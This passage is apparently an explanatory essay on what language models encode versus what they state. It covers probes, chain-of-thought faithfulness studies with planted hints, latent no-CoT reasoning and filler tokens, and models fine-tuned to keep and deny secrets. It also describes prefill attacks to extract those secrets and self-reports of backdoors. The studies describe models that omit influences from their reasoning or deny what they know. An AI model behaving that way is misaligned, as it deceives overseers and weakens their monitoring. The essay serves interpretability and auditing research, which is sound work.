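# What a language model says, what it could say if asked, and what it encodes but cannot say

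## The three levels of knowledge and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes the probability of each possible next word, and writes one word at a time. Users see only the words, but the model turns each word it reads into many thousands of numbers, and researchers can recover facts from those numbers that never appear in the model's text. "What the model knows" can therefore mean several things, and the difference matters to anyone deciding, for example, whether a model has detected that it is taking a safety test.

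A language model's knowledge can be divided into three levels. *Expressed knowledge* is what the model states in its output, including visible reasoning, without being asked for it specifically. *Unexpressed but verbalizable knowledge* is what the model has not stated but can report correctly when asked in some way that does not give away the answer. *Non-verbalizable latent knowledge* is what researchers can show the model encodes but the model cannot report, even when it tries.

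### One inference at each level

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a model to improve a letter to her landlord about moving the date her rent is due. The letter never states her job, but it mentions a run of night shifts, a handover that ran too long and an understaffed ward. The model infers that she is a nurse.

Suppose the model returns the improved letter and remarks that, as a nurse on rotating shifts, the writer could offer to pay on the day after payday. Her profession is then expressed knowledge. If the model returns only the letter, but answers "probably a nurse" when someone asks what the writer does for a living, her profession is unexpressed but verbalizable. Now suppose the model returns only the letter and gets the question wrong however anyone phrases it. Suppose also that researchers have trained a small classifier to pick out nurses from the model's internal numbers, using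 several thousand letters by people whose jobs they know. The classifier works on letters it wasn't trained on, and it correctly identifies this writer as a nurse. As far as these tests show, her profession is non-verbalizable latent knowledge.

A level applies to one piece of information, here the user's profession, in a particular model and conversation. The same model might mention her job but not that she sounds exhausted. A model that doesn't mention the job when it replies directly may well mention it if it can write out its reasoning first, and the job then counts as expressed. Further training, or even a few worked examples in the prompt, can move information between levels in either direction.

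### What happens between the letter and the reply

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part that processes the result at each position. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation.

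Each layer adds its result to a running total at that token, the residual stream, and every later layer reads from the total. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory. At the bottom of the stack it holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, one fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

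$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $W_U$ is the matrix, $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Everything a model states has to pass through that last step, which at each token only scores what could come next. After the word "ward" in the nurse's letter, the residual stream may carry a pattern correlated with her profession through most of the layers, while the final scores determine whether the next word is "was" or "has". A classifier can detect the pattern in the middle layers, but whether it reaches the output depends on what the later layers do with it.

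### Why a model stays silent

When a model's reply leaves out information the model has encoded, the reason is usually that nobody asked for it. A letter about rent doesn't need to mention the writer's profession, and a good reply omits most of what the model worked out while producing it. Asking one question is often enough to find out whether the model can state the missing information.

A model may also be unwilling, meaning only that it has a disposition, typically from training, to avoid or deny certain content. The clearest examples are artificial. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, researchers trained models to know and apply a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny having it when asked directly. Such a model could tailor its advice to a nurse's work schedule and still deny knowing the user's job. Because direct questions fail by design, the researchers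 built other methods. One is the prefill attack, in which the questioner writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. If the model then states the fact, the fact was already verbalizable but hard to elicit.

A model may also be unable to say what it encodes. A forum post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, describes tests that train a model to follow a rule and then check whether it can put the rule into words. The easiest rule is to output four to eight numbers in increasing order. A harder one has the model look up two symbols in a table, subtract their numbers, and use the result to look up a colour in another table. If a model does this correctly but then misdescribes what it did, it is unlikely to be hiding the rule, because training didn't reward it for doing so.

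A model may answer a direct question wrongly because it is unwilling to give the right answer or because it is unable to. Pressure should affect the two cases differently. Prefilling the start of the answer may overcome a denial, but it cannot create a missing route from the internal state to the words. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of technical notes from Oliver's Notes, lists several mechanisms that could cause such failures: a later component can lower the score of a word that an earlier one raised, the layers may never carry the information to where the final matrix reads it, or refusal training may divert the answer. The page recommends a causal test to tell these apart. If a component is suppressing the word, removing that component should bring the word back.

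A model may also fail to report an answer because it does not encode one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gave a small model descriptions of an ant moving on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was correct. The model answered YES every time, whatever the path length. After two or three moves, a classifier on its activations could partly separate true positions from false ones, with an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) After four to six moves, the AUC was 0.58. The model therefore gave the same answer whether its activations held some information about the correct answer or almost none.

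### Encoded does not mean used

The classifier in the nurse example is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the property, but not that the model uses it. The letter contains "ward" and "handover", and the activations carry information about those words. A probe trained on thousands of labelled letters can learn that such words go with nurses, even if the model itself never made that inference.

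To show use, someone has to change the activations and watch what happens. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, write the condition as

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z)),$$

where $Z$ is the internal variable, $Y$ is some measurable consequence, and $do$ marks an actual change to the model's state as opposed to an observation of it. For the nurse, $Z$ might be the strength of the activation pattern that the probe responds to, and $Y$ the chance that the advice mentions payday. Pierucci and colleagues also want random changes of matched size as a control, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. They have reason to insist on causal evidence: they cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which internal features lined up neatly with interpretable properties of the input and had little effect on the computation.

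Latent knowledge, as defined above, requires only that the model encode the information. A claim of latent knowledge is therefore fairly weak until an intervention shows that the model also uses the information, and readers who see "the model knows X internally" should check whether the author tested for encoding or for use. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a model's behaviour can depend on information that no current probe finds.

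### "Cannot say" depends on how people asked

The claim that a model cannot report something covers every possible prompt, and no one can try them all. An experiment can show only that the model failed to report it under certain prompts, in a certain number of attempts.

A model that fails to express something it encodes may still be able to express it with a different prompt. Villuri and colleagues had a model with 0.6 billion parameters judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, which half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's output scores also contained most of this information. The score for YES exceeded the score for NO by more when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.89), but the difference never fell below zero, so the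 model always answered YES. Four worked examples in the prompt removed that bias and accuracy rose to 82%, which shows that the model could state much of what it had seemed unable to say.

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with vocabulary. The researchers gave six open-weight models a definition and asked for the word, counting a failure only if the word was absent from all 21 attempts. Compared with a plain retry, supplying the word's first letter raised the share of words the models produced by 50 percentage points in English. Supplying the first character in Chinese raised it by 30 points. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but given the letter u, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples. The same model said it did not know the word after the experimenters rejected its wrong answer,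 so a model's statement that it doesn't know a word is also poor evidence that it doesn't.

The number of attempts matters by itself. A word that a model produces one time in ten has a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance of not appearing in 20 samples. If a word never appears in 20 samples, the model could still produce it up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence. When Xia and colleagues ran the uncued prompt 20 more times, they recovered 11% of the English words they had classified as failures.

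A question can also give away too much of the answer. A first letter narrows the search, and Xia and colleagues say they cannot tell from their controls whether a model retrieved a stored word or searched among words that fit both the letter and the definition. Multiple choice gives away more. When they replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models picked the wrong one in 28% to 41% of cases, which suggests how often plausibility alone leads a model to choose an option. "Is she a nurse, a plumber or a pilot?" has the same problem, because a model that had drawn no conclusion about the writer could draw one on reading the question.

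The better papers limit their claims to the prompts they used. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, correctly classified which capabilities a query calls for, on three axes at once, 94% of the time. The model itself was right 68% of the time when given four examples. The paper limits its claim about this gap to the prompting conditions it tested. That qualifier is necessary because a probe learns the boundaries between the categories from a labelled training set, and four examples may not be enough to convey them.

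A description from a second model cannot substitute for a report from the first. Researchers can train one model, a verbalizer, to turn another model's activations into sentences. It might well output "the writer is a nurse", but it may have inferred this from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that verbalizers can do well on some of the usual tests from the input text alone, as long as the two models have similar background knowledge. If the description does come from the activations, it shows that they encode the profession, which a probe would also have shown. The verbalizer was trained to put that information into words, but the model that wrote the letter may be unable to do so.

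The inference fails even when a model describes its own activations this way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses studies in which models explained their own internals better than other models could. It attributes the advantage to architecture, because a model already computes in its own internal format, while any other model has to learn to translate it.

### Where the dividing lines come from

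The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how. The concept of latent knowledge in a model comes from this idea, but the most careful application of tacit knowledge to language models uses a different, more technical notion.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes its account of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as a database does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match. It has tacit knowledge if the rule isn't written down anywhere but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule describes. For example, a network that finishes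 every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might have memorised each sentence separately, or one mechanism might produce all the answers. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases, because altering a shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower, whereas altering one memorised sentence would leave the others unchanged.

Davies thought that neural networks could not qualify. He required inputs with the same meaning to share an identical internal property that triggers the same mechanism, but in a neural network the pattern for "coffee" changes with the words around it. Budding argues that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have patterns that lie close together, as they do in a transformer. She cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change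 carried over to differently worded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, with some reason. The edits sometimes changed other facts or failed to generalise, and Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not locate the common cause.

Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense differs from latent knowledge as used above. Davies was concerned with how a system holds a fact, while the levels concern whether the system can put that fact into words. A model can therefore store the location of the Eiffel Tower tacitly and still state it whenever someone asks. But Davies's account supplies a standard for showing that a model uses what it encodes.

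The other distinctions come from work on AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a safety problem in which a model that predicts camera footage "knows" that someone has tampered with the camera, though the footage looks fine. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) made the gap between what a model encodes and what it expresses measurable for facts, by comparing how well its activations and its output probabilities identify correct answers. *Verbalizable Representations* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude, looks inside the model for the line between what it can and cannot say, in activations that are poised to become words. Anthropic describes these activations as covering "what it could talk about, if asked", and the paper concludes that they make up a small part of a much larger volume of processing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found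 a similar separation in a narrower case. It trained one set of probes for whether a model knows that a mathematical problem is solvable and another for whether it says so, and found that the two lie along distinct directions in the activations.

No single work seems to have stated the three-way division first. Pierucci and colleagues come closest, with two categories. The first is familiar content that is missing from a model's ordinary output but that better access could reveal. The second is distinctions that a model could not convey even if it tried to report everything, because no human concept matches them. The second category is too narrow to include the nurse example, because "nurse" is a human concept and a model may still fail to produce it. The division into expressed, verbalizable and latent knowledge combines Polanyi's observation with the measured gap between activations and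 answers, and with recent attempts to determine which activations can be put into words.

### Whether "knowledge" is the right word

Some philosophers would reject this vocabulary altogether. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers on language models have used "knowledge" haphazardly, often counting a model as knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. They set out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy: true belief that is consistent with everything else one believes, true belief with a justification, belief formed out of a concern for truth, belief that leads to correct predictions, and a basic state that cannot be broken down further.

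Whether a model counts as knowing something depends on which definition of knowledge is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, another open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These three answers contradict each other, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the consistency definition. It does know under the justification definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that current language models know anything and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% said that they do.

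A test can define each level without settling that dispute. Villuri and colleagues explicitly define two quantities this way. In their usage, a model *knows* a property at some layer to the degree that a linear classifier can predict the property from the activations there, and *expresses* it to the degree that the property can be predicted from the answer. Neither definition mentions belief or justification. "Verbalizable" can be measured in the same way once the set of questions and the number of attempts are specified.

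Defining knowledge by a classifier's success alone is too broad. The nurse's letter would count as knowing her profession if a classifier could identify it from the words alone. A probe result therefore needs to be compared with what a classifier can infer from the text. In the logic task, the best text-only baseline that Villuri and colleagues report reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the probe, and only the difference is evidence about the model.

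| Level | Test | Commonest false verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Record the output and any visible reasoning, without asking about the content | "It did not mention her job, so it did not notice" |
| Unexpressed but verbalizable | Ask in several ways that do not supply the answer, many times each, and check the replies against the truth | "It got the question wrong, so it cannot say", after one prompt or a handful of attempts |
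| Non-verbalizable latent | Show that a probe on the activations beats a classifier on the text alone, and that the model still fails under every fair way of asking tried; intervene on the activations before claiming use | "The probe finds it, so the model uses it and cannot report it" |

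## Recording what the model says, then asking for the rest

A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the nurse's letter may mention her job in one reply and not in the next. Anyone judging whether a model expressed something has to first decide how many replies to read and whether to count the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

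### One answer, many answers and token probabilities

Most users see a single answer. Researchers often make that answer repeatable by lowering the temperature, a number $T$ that divides the token scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the model samples from its ordinary distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so a token that scored almost as high never appears.

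Reading many sampled answers can lead to the opposite conclusion from reading one. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. (The answer is lead, number 82.) The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right in 20% of attempts, so anyone who collected one answer would probably have concluded that it couldn't do this. When Greenblatt added meaningless filler to the prompt, counting from 1 to 300, the model was right 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts, so its chance of success under those conditions was below about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

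For a single conversation, whatever the model wrote counts as expressed. A claim about the model in general should give a rate, such as 12 mentions of the job in 50 replies.

Token probabilities allow a tester to score an answer that never turns up in the samples. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a product over the answer's tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

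One pass through the model is enough to compute an answer's probability, even if the answer would appear only once in a million samples. But that probability is hard to interpret by itself. The probability that the model assigns to the nurse's job is split among "nurse", "a nurse on a hospital ward", "healthcare worker" and many other phrasings, and long phrasings get low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Every wrong answer also has some probability. So a tester has to compare the right answer with wrong ones of similar length and form, and check whether the right one is consistently more probable.

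A model that gives the right answer a relatively high probability still has not stated it, as the logic task from Villuri and colleagues showed. Such a probability is evidence that the model is close to being able to put the information into words, and a reason to try another prompt.

### Why the chain of thought counts as output

A chain of thought is made of ordinary tokens, which the model samples the same way as its answer and anyone with access can read. Its contents are therefore expressed knowledge, even if the user's screen doesn't show them. A tester should still record the chain of thought and the answer separately, because they can differ a great deal.

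Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and searched their output for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgment of the hints in what they show the user. But some of the gap may arise because the prompt asked the models to select one option, which they can do without discussing the hint.

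### Planted hints

A chain of thought can also leave out something that determined the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. They then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the best-known version, from 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the models usually didn't acknowledge the hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Rates were higher in a newer study by Young, which used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had picked this option in an earlier conversation, and an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. The five kinds that add text to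 the prompt produced 10,276 switched answers. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases and omitted it in the other 3,115. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and measured an acknowledgment rate of 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure for a model of the same name. He points out that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

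The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. Young's second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, this method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 was told to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can say it noticed the opinion without saying the opinion swayed it. On these figures, nearly every chain of thought mentioned the opinion, but only about half presented it as a reason for the answer.

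Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time and the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time. Young describes this as a difference between social pressure and rule-breaking. He also cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a chain of thought is least complete about influences that seem unremarkable, which include most inferences about a user. Model size explained very little. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had acknowledgment rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

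Some omissions may occur because a model that was unsure between two options moved to the hinted one by chance, and so had no influence to report. The true rate of acknowledgment would then be somewhat higher than the measured one. But training can make unacknowledged influence more common. Young reports that, in work by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, yet the models still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

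*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model discloses an influence inside its chain of thought. The researchers insert a fragment of reasoning that instructs the model to leave an expected name out of its answer. One fragment gives a fairly plausible reason for avoiding Einstein, that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and another expresses hatred of humans. The fragments changed the answers, and the models did not disclose this. In this case, a reader of the full chain of thought would have seen the reason, but someone relying on the model's later account would not.

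### How much a model can do without writing anything

Another way to gauge how much can stay unsaid is to forbid written reasoning and see how hard a task the model can still do. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), did this with easy mathematics problems. He estimated a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The method, which the evaluation group METR introduced, fits a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

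$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when $t = h$.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that rate continued, the best models of December 2026 would reach about nine minutes. The figures are rough because a model estimated how long the problems would take a person, and they cover only mathematics.

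Greenblatt's 2026 experiments tested models on questions in which one fact leads to another and the model doesn't write down the steps between. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. To answer radon, a model has to get from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon, but 86 never appears in its output. Greenblatt designed the questions so that memorised combinations and common guesses would rarely give the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4, from 2023. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, and he allows a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

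Recalling the facts seems to be part of what limits the model. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-step and three-step question right and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. He notes that this task is much simpler, since the model only has to match text at each step.

The filler results bear more directly on how far to trust a chain of thought. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The filler contains no information about the problem, so the gain must come from extra computation the model does while reading it. A model could in principle write a chain of thought about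 one subject while computing something about another, although these experiments don't show that models use ordinary reasoning text this way.

A time horizon measures what a model could leave unwritten, so it cannot show what the model did leave unwritten in a given conversation. Most inferences a tester cares about are well within that horizon. For example, a person who reads the nurse's letter needs a few seconds to guess her job. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to risk.

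### Ways of asking

Young's experiment examined only the chain of thought. It could show that a hint's influence was unexpressed, but not whether the models would have reported it if asked. A tester can find this out in several ways, and it makes sense to start with those that interfere least with the model.

Asking directly about the content ("What does the writer do for a living?") is better than asking about the model's processing ("Did you work out her job?"). The second question also requires the model to report on its own past states, which it may fail to do even if it knows the job. A correct answer shows that the job is verbalizable, but not that the model had inferred it while editing the letter. The letter is still in the context, so the question may have prompted the inference. An incorrect answer shows only that one wording didn't work.

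**Rephrasings.** New wordings are most useful if they change what the model has to produce. Villuri and colleagues' model always answered YES, so it would have given the same answer to a hundred more yes-or-no questions asked in the same direction. A tester can reverse the question so that the right answer is "no", ask for a sentence instead of a word, or ask for something that depends on the fact without naming it, such as which day that month would be best for the writer to meet her landlord. If the model fails on all of these, the wording is probably not the cause, but training may have taught the model to deny the fact however the question is asked.

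**Judging a proposed answer.** Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Normalised over the two options, this is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"} \mid q, a)}{p(\text{"True"} \mid q, a) + p(\text{"False"} \mid q, a)}$$

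The model no longer has to come up with the word itself, and the tester gets a graded score instead of a yes or no. A model that tends to agree may score every proposal above 0.5, so the useful test is whether the right answer scores higher than wrong ones.

Proposing an answer shows it to the model, as in multiple choice, so the wrong answers have to fit the letter about as well as the right one. Comparing "nurse" with "plumber" tests only whether the model can use the word "ward", while comparing "nurse" with "hospital porter" comes closer to testing the inference in question. If the model gives all the answers similar scores, it probably doesn't distinguish them in this format. But a model trained to reject correct guesses could give the right answer a low score even though it encodes that answer.

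Earlier text can bias a model's answers. In Young's experiment, telling models that they had previously picked a certain wrong option made them switch to it in 650 of 5,976 runs. Similarly, a model that has already said it can't tell what the writer's job is may stick to that answer. The tester can paste the letter into a new conversation and ask again, which removes the pressure to be consistent and any role or instruction that discouraged an answer. It also removes whatever the model had computed in the original conversation, so a correct answer shows that the model can infer the job from the letter, but not that it did so the first time. Failure is uninformative if the information came from earlier parts of the conversation that the tester didn't copy.

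**Training the model to report.** If a model fails because it hasn't been trained to give this kind of report, training may help. The tester fine-tunes it on questions paired with correct reports, then tests it on kinds of cases that were absent from the training set. If it succeeds, the result applies to the fine-tuned model and not necessarily to the original. The training may have built a new route from the activations to the words, or taught the model to infer the answer from the text. Failure shows only that this amount and kind of training wasn't enough. The tester needs a separate test to find out whether a trained report depends on the internal state it describes.

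### Models trained to keep a secret

To find out how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden knowledge they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) based theirs on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each on conversations in which the assistant gives hints about one secret noun and rejects wrong guesses. The noun never appears in the training data or the prompt, so each model had to work out what it was hinting at.

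To check that the models used their words to produce the hints, the researchers had a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, guess each word from the hints. It guessed correctly at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the Taboo models, and in 54.5% of all attempts. Models that had not learned their words could hardly have given such informative hints.

Asking for the word directly never worked. Prompts designed to trick the models into revealing it succeeded at least once in 17.5% of sets of ten attempts. But only 2.4% of individual attempts succeeded, and the right word was never the most frequent answer, so a single attempt would rarely have found it and a majority vote never would have. Prefilling the start of the model's answer revealed the word at least once for 15% of the models in a fresh context, and for 70% after three turns of the game. Prefilling probably worked better mid-game because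 the model was already working with its word.

The researchers also tried two white-box methods, which read the model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer to see which words score highest there. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features that people can often interpret. With each method, the top candidate was the secret word at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models. When five candidates were allowed, the figure rose to 75% for the logit lens and 55% for the autoencoder.

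In October 2025 a larger team including the same two lead researchers published *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, which adds two kinds of secret. The first is an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The team trained a model based on Llama 3.3 70B to follow the instruction without revealing or decoding it. The second is the user's gender. The team trained another model, again based on Gemma 2 9B, on 500 questions, such as how much iron the user should take each day, with answers that were right for only one gender, plus a smaller set in which it denied knowing the user's gender. No example stated the gender outright. The team also trained new Taboo models, with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag".

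To check that the models used their secrets, the team gave each a task that required the secret. The Taboo models had to give a hint about a word of their choice, and the Base64 model had to follow encoded instructions it had not seen in training. The gender model answered 400 two-option questions, including one about which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. All three did about as well as a model without this training that was told the secret in its prompt. The gender test is also a successful way of asking for the secret, because a model that claims to have no information about the user's gender mostly chooses the right option when it only has to reply with a letter.

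The team then measured how much each method helped a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret. The results below come from conversations in which someone asked for the secret directly. The auditor had one guess at the word and one at the gender, where chance is 50%. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and the figure is the best guess's similarity score out of 100.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
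|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Many examples of assistants giving up secrets, placed in the prompt | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| Output after adding random noise to the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Logit lens words | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Words whose embeddings resemble the activations | 2.8% | 52.2 | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
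| Completion of a prefilled answer | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| The model's guess at what the user would write next | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

For two of the three secrets, text-only methods scored nearly perfectly and outperformed every white-box method. The model could verbalize these secrets, but it had learned to withhold them when it spoke as the assistant and chose its own opening words. It revealed them when it spoke in another role or when its opening words were supplied.

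Every technique failed to elicit the secret word, but that isn't evidence that the model couldn't say it. The paper attributes the failure to training that strongly suppressed one particular English token. Combining the prefilled answer with a request for the word in another language notably improved the success rate.

The white-box results on the secret word depended heavily on what the model was doing at the time. On ordinary requests for hints, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the conversation alone and about 84% of the time with logit lens words added. When the model was refusing a direct question, the auditor guessed it 4.1% of the time with the logit lens words. A model can refuse without using the word in its computation, and its activations then often contain no trace of it. A tester who wants to find a secret in the activations should therefore give the model a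 task that requires the secret.

For an earlier draft, the team trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically good on the Taboo models. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Cywiński and colleagues trained the May models only on Taboo conversations, so their white-box results may be too high for the same reason.

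All of these secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* acknowledges that a secret learned over a long training process might be harder to extract, and that a patient questioner might have uncovered these secrets in a longer conversation without any special method.

### Models that cannot state their own rule

A model may also fail to answer even when nothing in its training rewarded silence. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested this with a dataset called ArticulateRules. A simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", labels five-word strings true or false. The model sees labelled examples and has to label new ones, then state the rule in its own words or pick it from two candidates.

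To check that a model was following the intended rule and not a similar one, the researchers also tested it on altered strings, with changes such as a misspelling, a translated word or a space in the middle of a word. They point out that even a model that labels every test string correctly could be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no test would reveal this unless it included the made-up word.

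On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with over 90% accuracy, including on altered strings, but in 200 attempts it never stated a rule correctly. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules and exceeded 15% on only one. The extra training did help GPT-3 choose between two candidate explanations, and it did better than chance on nine rules.

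GPT-3, at least, seems to have been unable to state the rule. It had no reason to hide a rule about lizards, it did poorly in more than one format, and training it to report the rule made little difference. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were in its prompt when it stated the rule. A capable reader could work out the rule from those examples alone, without knowing anything about how GPT-4 had produced its own labels.

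Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, removed that possibility. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as always taking the riskier of two gambles or writing insecure code. The training data didn't describe the behaviour or teach the models to describe themselves. Then they asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt. A model trained on risky choices described its attitude to risk with words such as "bold", and a model trained on insecure code said that it writes insecure code. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes tell that they had one, but by default they could not state what triggered it.

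*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* extends this result to models trained to keep secrets. The training data never explicitly mentioned the user's gender, so the gender model also had to infer it from examples. The model then learned to deny what it had inferred, but it could still state the gender correctly in over 95% of cases when someone wrote the opening of its answer. Evidently, a model can plainly state something it learned only implicitly, even after training that discouraged it from doing so.

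It is unclear why this works for gender and risk but failed for rules about word lists. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models in the later experiments, which may explain most of the difference. Training text also describes people as "female" or "risk-seeking" far more often than it states rules about the second word in a string, which may matter too. The table-lookup tests in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suggest that newer models still have trouble with arbitrary procedures. A broad trait is also easier to guess correctly, because only a few answers are plausible.

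### When to stop asking

A tester can always think of another question, so it helps to settle on a stopping rule before starting. A reasonable one is to call a piece of information unreported when the tester knows the truth from some other source and all of these hold:

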